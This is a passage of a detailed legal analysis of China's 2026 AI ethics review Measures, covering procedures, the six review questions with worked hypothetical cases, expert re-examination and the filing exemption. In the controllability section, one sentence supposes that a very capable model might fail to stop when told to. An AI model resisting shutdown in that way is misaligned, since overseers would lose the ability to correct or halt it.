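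A committee might still claim the power to approve a project subject to minor corrections, because the list in Article 16 ends in *deng* ("and so on"). Local paperwork will encourage this. The Suzhou charter keeps all four of the 2023 outcomes. It was issued two weeks after MIIT published the Measures, but the institute's leadership had adopted it in January. Chongqing's sample ballot has boxes for "agree", "agree after necessary changes" and "disagree", but none for a second review, even though the guideline lists that outcome. A committee that copies the ballot for an AI project has no box for the middle outcome in the Measures.

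### Deadlines and appeals

The committee or centre can extend the 30-day period for a decision if the case is complex or the documents need correcting, as long as it states the new deadline. The Measures do not limit the length of the extension. The committee or centre must give reasons if it refuses a project and must suggest any changes it wants.

An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days after receiving it to appeal. This is very short for a team that may need new test results to answer an objection. If the grounds are good enough, the committee or centre must make a new decision within seven working days. The 2023 text set no deadline for appeals but required them to be in writing, with reasons and supporting documents.

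Suppose a committee accepts an application on Monday 8 June 2026. Its decision is due by Wednesday 8 July. If the applicant receives a refusal that day, the last day to appeal is Monday 13 July. If the applicant appeals on that last day, and the seven working days for a new decision are counted from the appeal, the new decision is due by 22 July, a little over six weeks after acceptance.

The appeal goes to the body that made the decision, so the same members may judge whether their own reasoning was wrong. They also decide whether the grounds are good enough to reopen the case. Neither text requires different members to hear the appeal or provides for a further appeal to a higher body. The procedure can correct a factual mistake, such as a misreading of how long the chatbot stores conversations, but it does little for an applicant who believes the committee is biased or incompetent.

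### Projects with several partners

Article 18 allows partners in a project to recognise each other's review results, and the 2023 text leaves the arrangements to the lead organisation. Recognition is optional, so a partner can insist on its own review. It also does not replace the separate reviews an international project needs in each partner's country.

In an interview with 张 (2026) in *AI与伦理*, the medical ethicist Liu Junrong says that mutual recognition is meant to save time while maintaining quality, and warns that it does not mean "no review". Liu also says that ethics committees vary widely in competence, which is a good reason for a partner to read the whole file before accepting another committee's result.

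After the hospital's committee approves the program that ranks emergency patients, a second hospital with older patients and a different records system might join the project. The second hospital can reasonably accept the first committee's findings on how the algorithm works, but it should recheck the program's accuracy, because the tests involved other patients.

Mutual recognition also lets partners seek out a lenient reviewer. Article 12 leaves a single organisation little choice of where to apply, but five partner companies could have the most lenient committee review the project first and the other four recognise its result. Article 9 offers some protection, since each organisation remains responsible for managing its own ethics review.

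### The simplified procedure

Article 19 allows the simplified procedure on three grounds. The first is that the risks are no more likely or serious than the ordinary risks of daily life. A university program that ranks repair requests might qualify, since the worst likely result is a short delay to a minor repair. The 2023 text also accepted risks comparable to those of a health check-up, but the Measures omit this comparison. The test is hard to apply to widely used software, because daily life has no obvious equivalent of a small error that reaches a million people at once.

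The second ground for using the short route is a small change to an approved plan that does not raise the ratio of risk to benefit. Under the 2023 text, the change must not "affect" that ratio, which, read literally, excludes improvements. Under the Measures, a team that makes a safety improvement, such as adding a stop button, can clearly use the short route. The third ground covers follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much.

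The chair picks two or more members to do the review. The Measures do not require them to have any particular expertise, so the review depends heavily on whom the chair picks. Under the 2023 text, the decision must record why the committee used the simplified procedure.

A case goes to a full meeting if the reviewers reach a negative opinion, have doubts about any of the content or disagree. Two reviewers can therefore approve a project on their own, but they cannot refuse one. Under the 2023 text, a case also goes to a full meeting if a member requests it.

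This makes the simplified procedure attractive to a team that wants to avoid a full meeting, and the obvious way to qualify is to divide the project. After its first approval, the chatbot company might file four amendments over six months to add a voice, a nightly reminder, a personality that adapts to the user's mood, and a paid version with longer calls. Each change looks small, but together they make a product that lonely users would find much harder to stop using than the one the committee approved. A company could also split a new project into data collection, training and product design, and describe each part as routine.

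Neither text prohibits splitting a large change into several smaller amendments. The Measures also don't specify whether reviewers should compare an amendment with the original plan or with the latest version. A sensible committee would use the plan approved at its last full meeting and add up all the changes since then. It should also ask for the project's earlier ethics reviews, which are on the 2023 list of documents but not in Article 12. Chongqing's sample register of cases would not reveal splitting on its own, because it has no column linking an amendment to the original project. A team that goes beyond what the committee approved violates Article 47 of the 2023 Ethics Measures, but the article can be enforced only if someone notices the violation.

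### Emergencies

Article 27 requires every committee and service centre to have rules for reviews during public emergencies. These reviews should generally take no more than 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-examination, the first review should generally take no more than 36 hours.

After an earthquake, for example, a team might adapt a mapping program to find trapped people by their phones' locations. If the team had to wait 30 days, the program would come too late to help them. Commercial urgency, such as a competitor's product launch, is not a public emergency.

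Article 28 requires the committee or centre to maintain the quality of the review and to supervise the project more closely afterwards. The committee or centre may call in outside advisers if necessary, whereas the 2023 text requires an adviser whenever no member has the relevant expertise. It also forbids anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards. The earthquake team would still have to explain who can see the phone locations and when it will delete them.

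Institutions also use the word "emergency" in a different sense from Article 27. Under the Suzhou charter, an emergency meeting deals with serious problems that arise during a project. A committee with only that kind of rule has not yet met the article's requirements.

### Is this a government approval process?

Geopolitechs says the Measures set up a "quasi-administrative approval process". 段 and colleagues call the review an "entry permit" for AI in all its forms. Both descriptions are understandable from the project leader's side, because the leader must apply, may be refused, and cannot lawfully start without approval.

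The comparison with administrative approval is weaker on the reviewer's side. An official body decides an administrative approval, but here no official needs to see an ordinary application before the work begins. The usual reviewer is a committee that the applicant's own organisation set up, pays for and staffs. Under the Suzhou charter, for example, the institute's leadership meeting approves the list of committee candidates, the parent university's ethics committee confirms it, and the institute then appoints the members and funds their work.

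Such a committee can still have real power inside its organisation, because the same charter forbids administrators to approve a project that the committee has not agreed to. If managers respect that rule, a refusal by colleagues stops a project as effectively as a refusal by a ministry. Unlike a ministry, however, the committee depends on the applicant for its budget.

Writing before the Measures, the legal scholar 赵 (2025) argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that an AI ethics review is a judgement of whether a project is reasonable, and that it rests on social norms which are not themselves compulsory. He also finds that reviews in China are often a formality. The duty to obtain a review is compulsory even if the standards are loose, so his first point needs some adjustment. But his more modest description fits ordinary projects better than "quasi-approval" does, because the state requires organisations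 to check themselves and can punish those that do not.

The label is more accurate when the reviewer is a service centre, which works under official supervision. It is most accurate for projects on the re-examination list, where a government department organises the second panel and the committee must base its decision on that panel's opinion under Article 24.

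## The six questions reviewers must answer

Article 15 of the Measures lists six matters for committees and service centres to concentrate on when reviewing every project: human well-being, fairness and justice, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, accountability and traceability, and privacy. Most of the detail is written as "whether" questions, such as whether the team has a plan for emergencies.

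Xinhua's official announcement listed only the first three questions, omitting those on explanations, record-keeping and privacy. MIIT's explanation, published a week later, lists all six, as does Zhu.

Five of the six questions in Article 15 have counterparts in the 2021 ethical norms. The exception is transparency, where the norms had ethical literacy. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's translation, had five items and began with fairness. Well-being came last, in an item that also covered staff qualifications and emergency plans, and privacy had no item. The final text puts well-being first and gives privacy its own item. MIIT's explanation gives no reason for either change. The new order suggests that a committee should ask whether a project is worth doing before asking how well the team will manage it, but the article does not rank the questions.

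The measures assign no scores or weights to the six questions, and they do not specify whether a bad answer to one question is enough for a refusal. One committee could approve a valuable medical program even though nobody can explain how it works, while another could refuse the same program for that reason alone.

### Human well-being

Reviewers ask whether the project has scientific and social value, whether its aims contribute to human well-being and sustainable development, and whether the benefits justify the risks. The Chinese text separates "scientific value" and "social value" with only a list comma, so it is unclear whether a project needs both. If it does, much commercial development would struggle to meet this requirement, since adapting an existing model to draft invoices, for example, adds nothing to science. Most committees will probably accept either.

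The best evidence about the hospital program that ranks emergency patients would come from old records. Suppose that in 10,000 past cases the program would have moved 60 urgent patients forward and 8 other urgent patients back. As well as the net gain, the committee needs to know who the 8 are, for instance whether most of them are old people who describe pain differently, and whether a nurse would have noticed the mistakes.

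Article 15 also does not specify whose benefits count. The companion chatbot may bring its maker revenue, comfort most of its users and make a few of them dependent. The ethicist Wang Guoyu told 刘 that the August 2026 guideline on medical imaging puts well-being first so that researchers give priority to patients' interests. Outside medicine the order may differ. In May 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published ethics guidelines for AI applications that put national interest and social order first and individual well-being second, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

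CSET's introduction to the draft describes review as partly meant to confirm that technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". None of the six questions mentions social order, but Article 2 includes risks to public order among those that bring a project within the rules, so a committee can count such risks when weighing a project's risks against its benefits.

A project would clearly fail this question if its benefit to the developer came from harming others, as with software that detects when a gambler is most likely to place another bet. Few applicants will describe their project that way, so the committee has to look at how the product makes money.

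### Fairness and justice

Second, reviewers ask whether the criteria for selecting training data and the system's design are reasonable. They also ask whether the team has taken measures against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", and whether it has kept decisions, resources and opportunities objective and inclusive. The draft called for more complete and diverse data. The final wording is better, because a larger dataset can repeat the same bias, and a team should be able to defend what it included and left out.

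The Measures do not define discrimination. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (China Center for Information Industry Development, 2025) describes discriminatory risk as unjust value judgements or decisions about particular groups, but does not define "unjust". The imaging guideline is more practical. 刘 reports that it requires researchers to look for bias and correct it when they collect and label data and when they train and evaluate the model, with special attention to children, older people and patients with rare diseases.

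Algorithmic exploitation (*suanfa yazha*) means using software to get more out of people than they could reasonably be expected to give. The standard example is delivery riders. A platform might allow 40 minutes per trip and fine riders who are late. To avoid fines, riders speed and jump red lights, and their average falls to 34 minutes. The algorithm shortens the limit based on these recent trips, so the riders go faster still. The limit becomes dangerous without any engineer choosing it, because the data reflects riders' fear of fines. Ride-hailing software can similarly estimate the lowest fare each driver will accept and offer less to drivers who cannot afford to refuse.

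In 2021 Chinese regulators told food-delivery platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm". A committee that reviews a dispatch system could ask for delivery time limits based on trips at legal speeds. It could also ask for figures on accidents and on hourly earnings, with waiting time counted as work. But the Measures do not define where efficient scheduling becomes exploitation. Customer surveys will not help, since customers are usually happy with faster delivery.

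### A hiring model with a ratio of 0.70

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model on ten years of its own hiring records to decide who gets an interview. In a test, the model passes 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 210 of 1,000 women (21%), so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.70. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true rates were equal, a gap this wide would appear in fewer than one test in 100,000.

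The Measures set no threshold for such a ratio, so a Chinese committee must decide whether 0.70 is a problem. In the United States, a long-standing rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 in employment tests as a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.80 here, 240 women would have to pass.

The committee would want to know where the gap comes from. Perhaps the model gives lower scores to applicants with a career break of more than a year, most of whom are mothers in this company's records. The committee could ask the team to retrain the model without data on career breaks and report the new ratio and any loss of accuracy. It could also ask who counted as a good applicant in the old records, because the model has learned to imitate the managers who made those decisions.

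Suppose the company then has experienced recruiters read all 2,000 applications without seeing the model's results.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, in the recruiters' view | 400 | 280 |
| Passed by the model | 300 | 210 |
| Passed and qualified | 240 | 168 |
| Share of all applicants who pass | 30% | 21% |
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 60% | 60% |

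The model fails demographic parity, a definition of fairness that requires both groups to pass at the same rate. It fully satisfies another definition, equal opportunity, which requires qualified people in both groups to have the same chance of passing.

Equalizing the overall pass rates would make the pass rates among qualified applicants unequal. To raise the women's pass rate to 30%, the company must pass 90 more women. If half of them are qualified, 213 of the 280 qualified women would pass, or 76%, compared with 60% of the qualified men, who could reasonably complain. Without changing the men's results, the company could satisfy both definitions only by passing 90 unqualified women, which would be absurd. The conflict arises because the recruiters judged 40% of the men and 28% of the women to be qualified. If those shares were equal, one model could meet both definitions.

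The recruiters may be wrong. If they share the managers' prejudices and overlooked 120 qualified women, then 400 women were qualified, the same number as men. The model passed at most 210 of them, or 52.5%, so it fails the second definition too.

Article 15 does not specify which definition to use. "Inclusivity" in access to opportunities suggests equal pass rates, and "objectivity" suggests equal treatment of the qualified, but two words are weak evidence for either reading. A committee could defend approving the model, sending it back or refusing it. It should at least make the company state which definition it uses and why, and put the figures in the file so that later reviewers have a basis for comparison.

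### Controllability and trustworthiness

A robust system keeps working acceptably when conditions differ from those in its training. Reviewers ask whether the system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference. For the delivery robot that decides when to cross a road, the team could report how often it misses a pedestrian at noon, at dusk, in heavy rain and with mud on the camera. The team should also test deliberate interference, such as a sticker that makes the software misread a road sign.

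An accuracy of 99% on sunny afternoons is weak evidence of how the robot will perform on a wet night. If the error rate jumps in the rain and the team has no plan to keep the robot indoors, the project fails this test. Most cases will be less obvious, because the Measures don't set an acceptable error rate or list the conditions to test. No team can test everything that might happen on a street, so reviewers should also ask what the robot does when its confidence is low, and whether stopping in the middle of the road is safe.

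They then ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operations. A stop button is the simplest way to allow this, but people have to use it in time. A nurse who has watched the ranking program get things right for months may stop checking it. The hospital could insert 20 wrong rankings in an exercise and count how many the nurses correct. If they catch only three, they have the authority to intervene but mostly fail to use it when it is needed.

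The word "users" (*shiyongzhe*) also leaves out people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as a pedestrian in front of a robot or a patient in a queue. "Basic operations" is unclear for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. It could mean that the user must approve each payment, or only that the user must be able to stop the next one. A very capable model might also fail to stop when told to.

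The last question is whether the team has made plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. Unlike the draft, the final article mentions only making these plans. Committees would do well to apply the stricter test in MIIT's explanation, since a plan is easy to write.

### Transparency and explainability

The team must reasonably disclose what the system is for, how it works, how people interact with it and its potential risks. The draft used "timely" instead of "reasonably". The new word lets a company keep some trade secrets, but the article does not specify how many, or whether the information is for users, regulators or the public. The notice users will see is the easiest evidence to judge. If the chatbot company mentioned "personalised memory technology" in its notice but didn't tell users that the software stores their confessions, the disclosure would not be reasonable.

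Explainability is harder. A small decision tree sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, so anyone can follow the path from the first question to the answer. But a large language model produces each word through calculations with billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

Engineers can partly explain a model's output, but they cannot yet give a complete account of why a large model produced a particular answer. They can change one part of the input, such as removing the career break from a job application, and see whether the output changes. They can calculate which parts of an X-ray contributed most to a diagnosis. Researchers can also find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, and trace some of the steps between them. A model can be asked to explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match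 the calculation behind the answer.

Under Article 15, reviewers ask whether the team uses effective technical means to improve explainability, so a large model can pass without a full explanation. But "effective" is not defined, and a coloured map laid over an X-ray to show the basis for a diagnosis can look convincing yet be unreliable. The committee could ask the team to cover the highlighted area and run the model again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the map probably doesn't show the reason for it.

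A rejected job applicant needs a different explanation than an engineer does. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she could change. The article does not distinguish between these audiences, so the committee has to ask which audience the team has in mind.

### Accountability and traceability

Reviewers ask whether logs and similar measures record enough information about the data, algorithm, model and system at each stage to make the whole chain traceable. A log is a dated record that software keeps of its own operation. If a family complains in November about a patient's place in the queue in March, the hospital should be able to find the model version, the information it received, the ranking it produced and any change the nurse made.

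A committee can test this before approval by picking one result from the team's trials and asking for its history. The team fails if it has since replaced the model and kept no copy of the old one. For generative models, the log must contain the output itself, because these models usually generate words partly at random and a second run may produce a different answer.

The article does not specify how long logs must be kept or who may read them. It also drops a purpose included in the draft, that of identifying the stage at which something went wrong and who was responsible. This is unfortunate because even a perfect record of the queue does not show whether the hospital or the software firm is responsible for the mistake. The partners can assign responsibility in their contract, which the committee can ask to see.

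This question also covers staff qualifications, which must meet the "relevant requirements". The article does not specify what these are. Unlike doctors, people who train models have no general licence, so reviewers will mostly have to look at what the team has built before.

### Privacy

The last question is whether the team has taken sufficient measures to protect private data when it collects, stores, processes and uses the data, and when it develops new data technologies. For example, a tool that links anonymous records from several databases might reveal whose records they are.

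The chatbot company could show what its users agreed to, who can open their conversations and when it deletes them. It should also check what the model has memorised, because deleting a conversation from the company's database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. To test this, engineers can put an invented telephone number into the training data and later try to make the model repeat it. If it does, it may repeat real numbers too. According to 刘, the imaging guideline requires a way for people to withdraw permission to use their data. Once a model is trained, honouring a withdrawal could mean expensive retraining, so a committee should ask about it before training starts.

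"Private data" (*yinsi shuju*) is a loose term. China's Personal Information Protection Law regulates "personal information", which covers far more than secrets, so a team that protected only secrets might satisfy a narrow reading of Article 15 and still break that law.

Privacy also conflicts with traceability. Full logs of the chatbot's conversations would help in investigating a user's death, but they would also be the company's most sensitive records. The article gives no rule for choosing between the two. The company might encrypt the logs, limit access to two named people and delete them after a fixed time. The committee would then have to decide whether that time is long enough to investigate complaints.

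### Standards that reviewers can use

Several Chinese documents give committees more concrete guidance. Cities in MIIT's pilot use existing guidelines on AI ethics risk assessment and on generative AI ethics as reference standards, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026).

The most detailed scale is in YD/T 7173-2026, a recommended industry standard on managing the risks of AI systems, in force since 1 November 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies. The standard has four risk levels: severe, high, medium and low (宋, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*). Low risks include a small financial loss or limited damage to an organisation's reputation, while severe risks include a halt to its key business or a leak of key data. The standard separately grades unacceptable risks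 as major, moderate or general hazards.

It also includes a checklist that matches sources of risk with ways to control them. One category covers failing to tell people what a model can and cannot do, spreading unlabelled false information, and processing personal information without consent. Developers must show that they can manage risk in eight respects: reliability, controllability, safety, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and accountability. The concrete requirements include visible and hidden labels on generated content, and model audits that allow independent checks of how a system runs and what it produces.

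The standard has two weaknesses for an ethics committee. The examples of risk levels in 宋's report concern damage to organisations, so it is not obvious which level would apply if a patient died because a program moved her down the queue. The eight respects cover the last five points of Article 15 well, but none corresponds to human well-being, so reviewers must judge whether a project is worthwhile without a scale.

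The TC260 guidelines are more helpful on harm to people. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) lists impacts on six areas: human control, public order, individual thinking and social values, polarisation and discrimination, life and fundamental rights, and the environment. Impacts on individual thinking and social values include over-reliance and disconnection from others, so the chatbot company's reviewers could use this category directly. The guidelines also advise developers not to pursue performance figures alone, and service providers to let people opt out, collect as little data as possible and have a way to intervene in emergencies.

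But the guidelines are also principles. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) quotes a description of them as a "principle-based and reference technical document", and SESEC notes that they create no new rules. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls them the first comprehensive guidance on ethics across the AI life cycle. It counts the Measures among earlier texts that were soft law, limited to one sector or fragmented. None of those labels fits the Measures well, because the review is compulsory and Article 15 covers nearly the same topics as the guidelines.

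Committees reviewing generative AI can also borrow from GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic safety requirements for such services, which took effect in November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures, and an annex of assessment methods takes up more than half of its pages. According to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, the final version adds procedures for keeping personal information out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. An ethics committee is in a slightly better position because it can ask for evidence before the work begins.

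Associations also publish voluntary "group standards", and a committee should check who wrote them. *生成式人工智能的道德设计规范* (2025), a specification for the ethical design of generative AI, comes from a young entrepreneurs' association in a district of Guangzhou, although Zhejiang University was among the drafters. A federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi issued *生成式 AI 内容安全与伦理审查规范* (2025), which covers content safety and ethics review. Either may be sound, but an applicant who can choose among such texts can pick the one that is easiest to meet, and a federation of companies has a stake in what a standard requires of its members.

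### Could a committee approve anything?

Article 15 uses the word "reasonable" three times, "effective" twice and "sufficient" twice, and it contains no numbers. A committee that wants to approve a project can therefore nearly always find a way to justify it. Several of the questions make approval even easier because they concern only whether the team has taken a measure, not whether it works. The company with the hiring model could write a policy against bias, train its engineers and produce a quarterly report, then truthfully answer that it has taken measures against discrimination even though the ratio was still 0.70.

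Vague criteria also hurt honest applicants, who cannot predict what a committee will accept. If it rejects their application, they have three working days to appeal and little to base the appeal on.

The lack of figures is partly justified, because the same article has to cover a leaf classifier, a dispatch system for riders and a program that ranks emergency patients. An error rate that is harmless in a leaf classifier could kill an emergency patient, and any figure that suited all three systems would be useless. A number written into the Measures in 2026 might also be out of date before the ministries could agree on a new one. It makes more sense to keep the criteria general and put the figures in standards for particular uses, which Article 34 allows provinces, ministries and scientific societies to write. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on technology ethics in MIIT's field,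 told Zhu that abstract principles must become quantifiable technical indicators. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, sees Chinese regulation moving from broad principles to more detailed and operational rules. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that China was also drafting an international standard on generative AI risks with other countries.

The reply justifies the way Article 15 is written better than it justifies relying on the article today. According to 刘, even the imaging guideline, which covers a single use of AI in medicine, requires "appropriate" levels of sensitivity and specificity (how often a program finds a disease that is there, and how often it correctly finds none). MIIT concedes that the standards are incomplete. Until they improve, a committee can get some of the benefit of a threshold by requiring the applicant to propose one before the tests begin. If the hiring company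 had promised a ratio of at least 0.80 in its plan, or had committed to equal opportunity and explained why, it would be much harder to decide afterwards that 0.70 was reasonable.

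## Expert re-examination of high-risk projects and the exemption for registered services

The criteria are loose, so the outcome of a review depends largely on who applies them. For most projects, one ethics committee or service centre decides. For three kinds of development, Articles 21 to 24 of the Measures require a panel of outside experts to check the initial opinion before the committee makes its decision. Article 26 lets an organisation skip the panel if certain other rules, mainly those of the internet regulator, already cover the ethics of the same work.

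### The three kinds of development on the list

The re-examination list in the annex names the development of:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

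All three entries on the 2026 list come from the annex to the 2023 Ethics Measures, which has seven. The other four concern biology and medicine: synthesising new species, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, altering the genes of human embryos or reproductive cells, and clinical trials of brain implants for neurological and mental illness. The AI entries are identical in the Chinese text of the 2023 annex and in MIIT's explanation of the 2026 list, so the drafters did not change them in the two and a half years during which companion chatbots and AI agents became ordinary products. MIIT and MOST can adjust the list at any time, for instance by adding the most capable general-purpose models, which the list does not name.

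**Human–machine systems.** The Chinese term, *renji ronghe*, literally means "human–machine fusion". In the 2023 annex it comes directly after brain implants, which suggests that the drafters had in mind devices joined to the body, such as a robotic arm that responds to nerve signals. A chatbot on a phone is not joined to its user's body, but the entry also mentions emotions, which a companion chatbot affects far more directly than a robotic arm does. 段 and colleagues think human-like AI may well be on the list and that companion robots could fall directly under this entry, though they do not discuss the word "fusion". The company in Hangzhou would be wise to assume that its chatbot is listed.

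The translations also differ on whether a system must affect behaviour, emotions and health, or just one of them. CSET's translation joins the three with "or", while Geopolitechs's uses "and". The Chinese has "and", but follows the three with *deng* ("and so on"), which makes them look like examples. A strong effect on one of them is therefore probably enough, though the list does not define "strong".

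**Opinion-shaping systems.** 段 and colleagues give large-scale virtual streamers and AI opinion leaders as examples. A program that ranks news for millions of readers is another plausible example. The entry applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of their makers' intent, and sets no minimum number of users. A general-purpose chatbot that answers political questions could therefore qualify even if it wasn't built to persuade.

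The internet regulator has long used a similar phrase, "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", to decide which online services need a safety assessment. Its 2018 rules apply the phrase to forums, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and other channels through which the public can express views. The re-examination list is narrower as worded, because it requires both the ability to mobilise opinion and the ability to steer social consciousness. The Measures contain no guidance on how a committee would recognise the second ability.

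The entry for autonomous decision systems has two conditions: a high degree of autonomy and a dangerous setting. A delivery robot that decides when to cross a road meets both. A hospital program that ranks emergency patients is harder to classify if a nurse must confirm each ranking. If nurses confirm 99% of the rankings within two seconds, they formally make the decision, but the program makes it in practice, and the entry does not specify which counts. The word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an AI agent that controls a power station or repairs a bank's network might also be covered.

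The organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list of those that need expert re-examination. If it decides that a chatbot project is not a human–machine system, no outside expert will review it, and no article requires anyone to confirm the classification. The main deterrent to misclassification is Article 47 of the 2023 Ethics Measures, which makes it a violation to run a listed project without re-examination.

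### Who convenes the panel and how it decides

Where an organisation applies depends on its place in the state hierarchy. State-owned enterprises under the central government apply to the responsible department of the State Council, as do universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central Party or state bodies. All other organisations apply to the department their provincial government has put in charge of AI ethics. A private company of any size therefore applies to its provincial department, which for the chatbot company is in Zhejiang. In a joint project, the lead partner applies. Article 22 is written for organisations, so a listed system built by a self-employed developer has no obvious applicant.

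The department then forms a panel under Articles 28 to 30 of the 2023 Ethics Measures. The panel needs at least five members in total, including technical experts and specialists in ethics and law, so three engineers, an ethicist and a lawyer would be enough. CSET's translation seems to require at least five technical experts plus the ethics and law specialists, but the Chinese sentence lists all of these people before giving the minimum of five. Members of the committee that gave the first opinion cannot sit on the panel, and the experts must declare any direct interest in the case.

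The panel receives the original application, the committee's opinion and anything else the department asks for. It can also require the committee and the researchers to provide explanations. It then agrees or disagrees, and at least two-thirds of all its members must support the result, which means four votes on a panel of five. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, whereas an ethics committee counts only the members present. If the panel splits three to two, it has no valid opinion, and the rules do not provide for this.

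The panel mainly judges the committee's opinion rather than reviewing the project from the beginning. It checks whether the opinion was compliant, meaning consistent with the law, national provisions and ethical requirements, and whether it was reasonable. To be reasonable, the opinion must rest on a full and proper assessment of the risks and safeguards, in light of the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science. These two considerations give a panel some room to accept a risk because the country wants the technology.

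Suppose the chatbot company's committee approved a plan to shorten sessions for anyone who uses the chatbot for more than three hours a day. The expert panel might have preferred a two-hour limit, but the committee's opinion could still be reasonable if it had looked at test results and explained its choice. If the committee had only written that the risk of dependence was low, the panel should disagree. The panel may also examine "other content" that it considers necessary, so experts who want to investigate further can do so.

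The department must reply within 30 days of receiving the application. The Measures drop the word "generally", which qualified this deadline in the 2023 text. Article 24 requires the committee to decide on the basis of the panel's opinion, so the committee could hardly approve a project that the panel had rejected. An appeal would not help the applicant much then, because it goes to the committee, which cannot overrule the experts.

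A province can attach further consequences for publicly funded research. In 2025, Hunan's science department and four other provincial bodies issued rules on the ethics of provincial science projects (*湖南省科技计划项目科技伦理管理工作规范*). Under these rules, a project that fails either the committee's review or the re-examination loses its place in the funding programme.

### The exemption in Article 26

Article 26 applies to AI work that is already subject to "registration, filing, administrative approval" or similar measures. Its examples are deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. If those measures make ethical compliance "a condition of approval, content of regulation", the organisation may skip the expert re-examination, but it still needs the first review by its committee or a service centre.

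Article 34 of the 2023 Ethics Measures contains an older version of this exemption, which names only administrative approval and covers other measures with "etc." The 2026 Measures add registration and filing, which are both much more common for AI than approval. They also omit a sentence requiring regulators and organisations to carry out their ethics responsibilities strictly when relying on the exemption.

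The unofficial translations differ on the condition because the Chinese separates "condition of approval" and "content of regulation" with only a list comma. CSET's translation of the draft, which had the same wording, requires both, while Geopolitechs' translation requires only one. If both were necessary, few filings could qualify, since a filing is not formally an approval. Article 26 expressly mentions filings, so Geopolitechs' translation fits it better.

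The exemption also has a timing problem, because an ethics review takes place before development begins, while a company normally files a service around its launch, perhaps a year later. Article 26 refers to work on which the state "implements" such measures, and this wording does not seem to require a completed filing. A company could then claim the exemption at the start because it will have to file eventually. If it later abandons the launch or keeps the system for internal use, it never files, and nobody outside the company or its service centre has examined the project.

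The article does not specify who decides whether the exemption applies. The chatbot company should ask the provincial department and keep a written record of the answer.

### What the filing rules require on ethics

Whether the exemption works depends on the rules for each type of service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), summarises the two older sets of rules, which cover recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Providers of recommendation algorithms with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity must file the algorithms and carry out a safety assessment. For deep synthesis, the duty to file also applies to companies that supply the technology to others.

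Article 7 of each set of rules requires providers to maintain ethics review. The recommendation rules also forbid algorithms that violate ethics by, for example, drawing users into addiction or excessive spending. But a provider has ten working days after launch to file a recommendation algorithm, and the regulator must accept the filing if the papers are complete. The regulator can therefore supervise ethics, but filing does not depend on it.

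Article 4 of the rules on generative AI, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires providers to respect social morality and ethics. Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion. Neither article mentions an ethics review.

Companion services have been subject to additional rules since 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must have a safety management system that includes ethics review. Before launch, they must send a safety assessment to the provincial office of the internet regulator. The assessment covers training data, users in extreme situations, the protection of minors and elderly people, and complaint handling, among other subjects. The firm's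 list of subjects does not include the result of the ethics review.

| Rules | Duty concerning ethics | Is ethics a condition of filing? | Case for the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Maintain ethics review; no algorithms that violate ethics | Not expressly | Fair |
| Deep synthesis (2023) | Maintain ethics review | Not expressly | Fair |
| Generative AI services (2023) | Respect social morality and ethics | Not expressly | Weak |
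| Companion services (2026) | Maintain ethics review | Not expressly | Fair, though Article 26 does not name these services |

Duan (段) and colleagues give the example of a companion service, which may skip the re-examination if two conditions are met: the company has completed its safety assessment and algorithm filing, and the filing process makes ethics a condition of approval. They do not claim that the second condition is met, so a company that relies on the first alone is taking a risk.

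### How much of the opinion category remains

The number of services that might use the exemption is growing quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed a national filing and local regulators had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals had reached 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 new filings from September and October included one human-like interaction service.

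The totals show how common the filing route has become for products that interact with the public, but not how many re-examinations Article 26 has made unnecessary. They count services, while the re-examination list concerns development projects, and one model may support hundreds of services.

On the looser reading of Article 26, little of the opinion category would still need expert re-examination. Nearly any public chatbot, feed or video generator that could mobilise opinion would also have to file, because the regulator's test is broader than the one on the list. Re-examination would still apply to systems that never reach the public, such as persuasive bots that a university builds for a closed experiment, or a program that a company sells to a government office to predict which messages will calm a protest. It might also apply to a model intended only for foreign users, because the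 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover development without a service to the public in mainland China.

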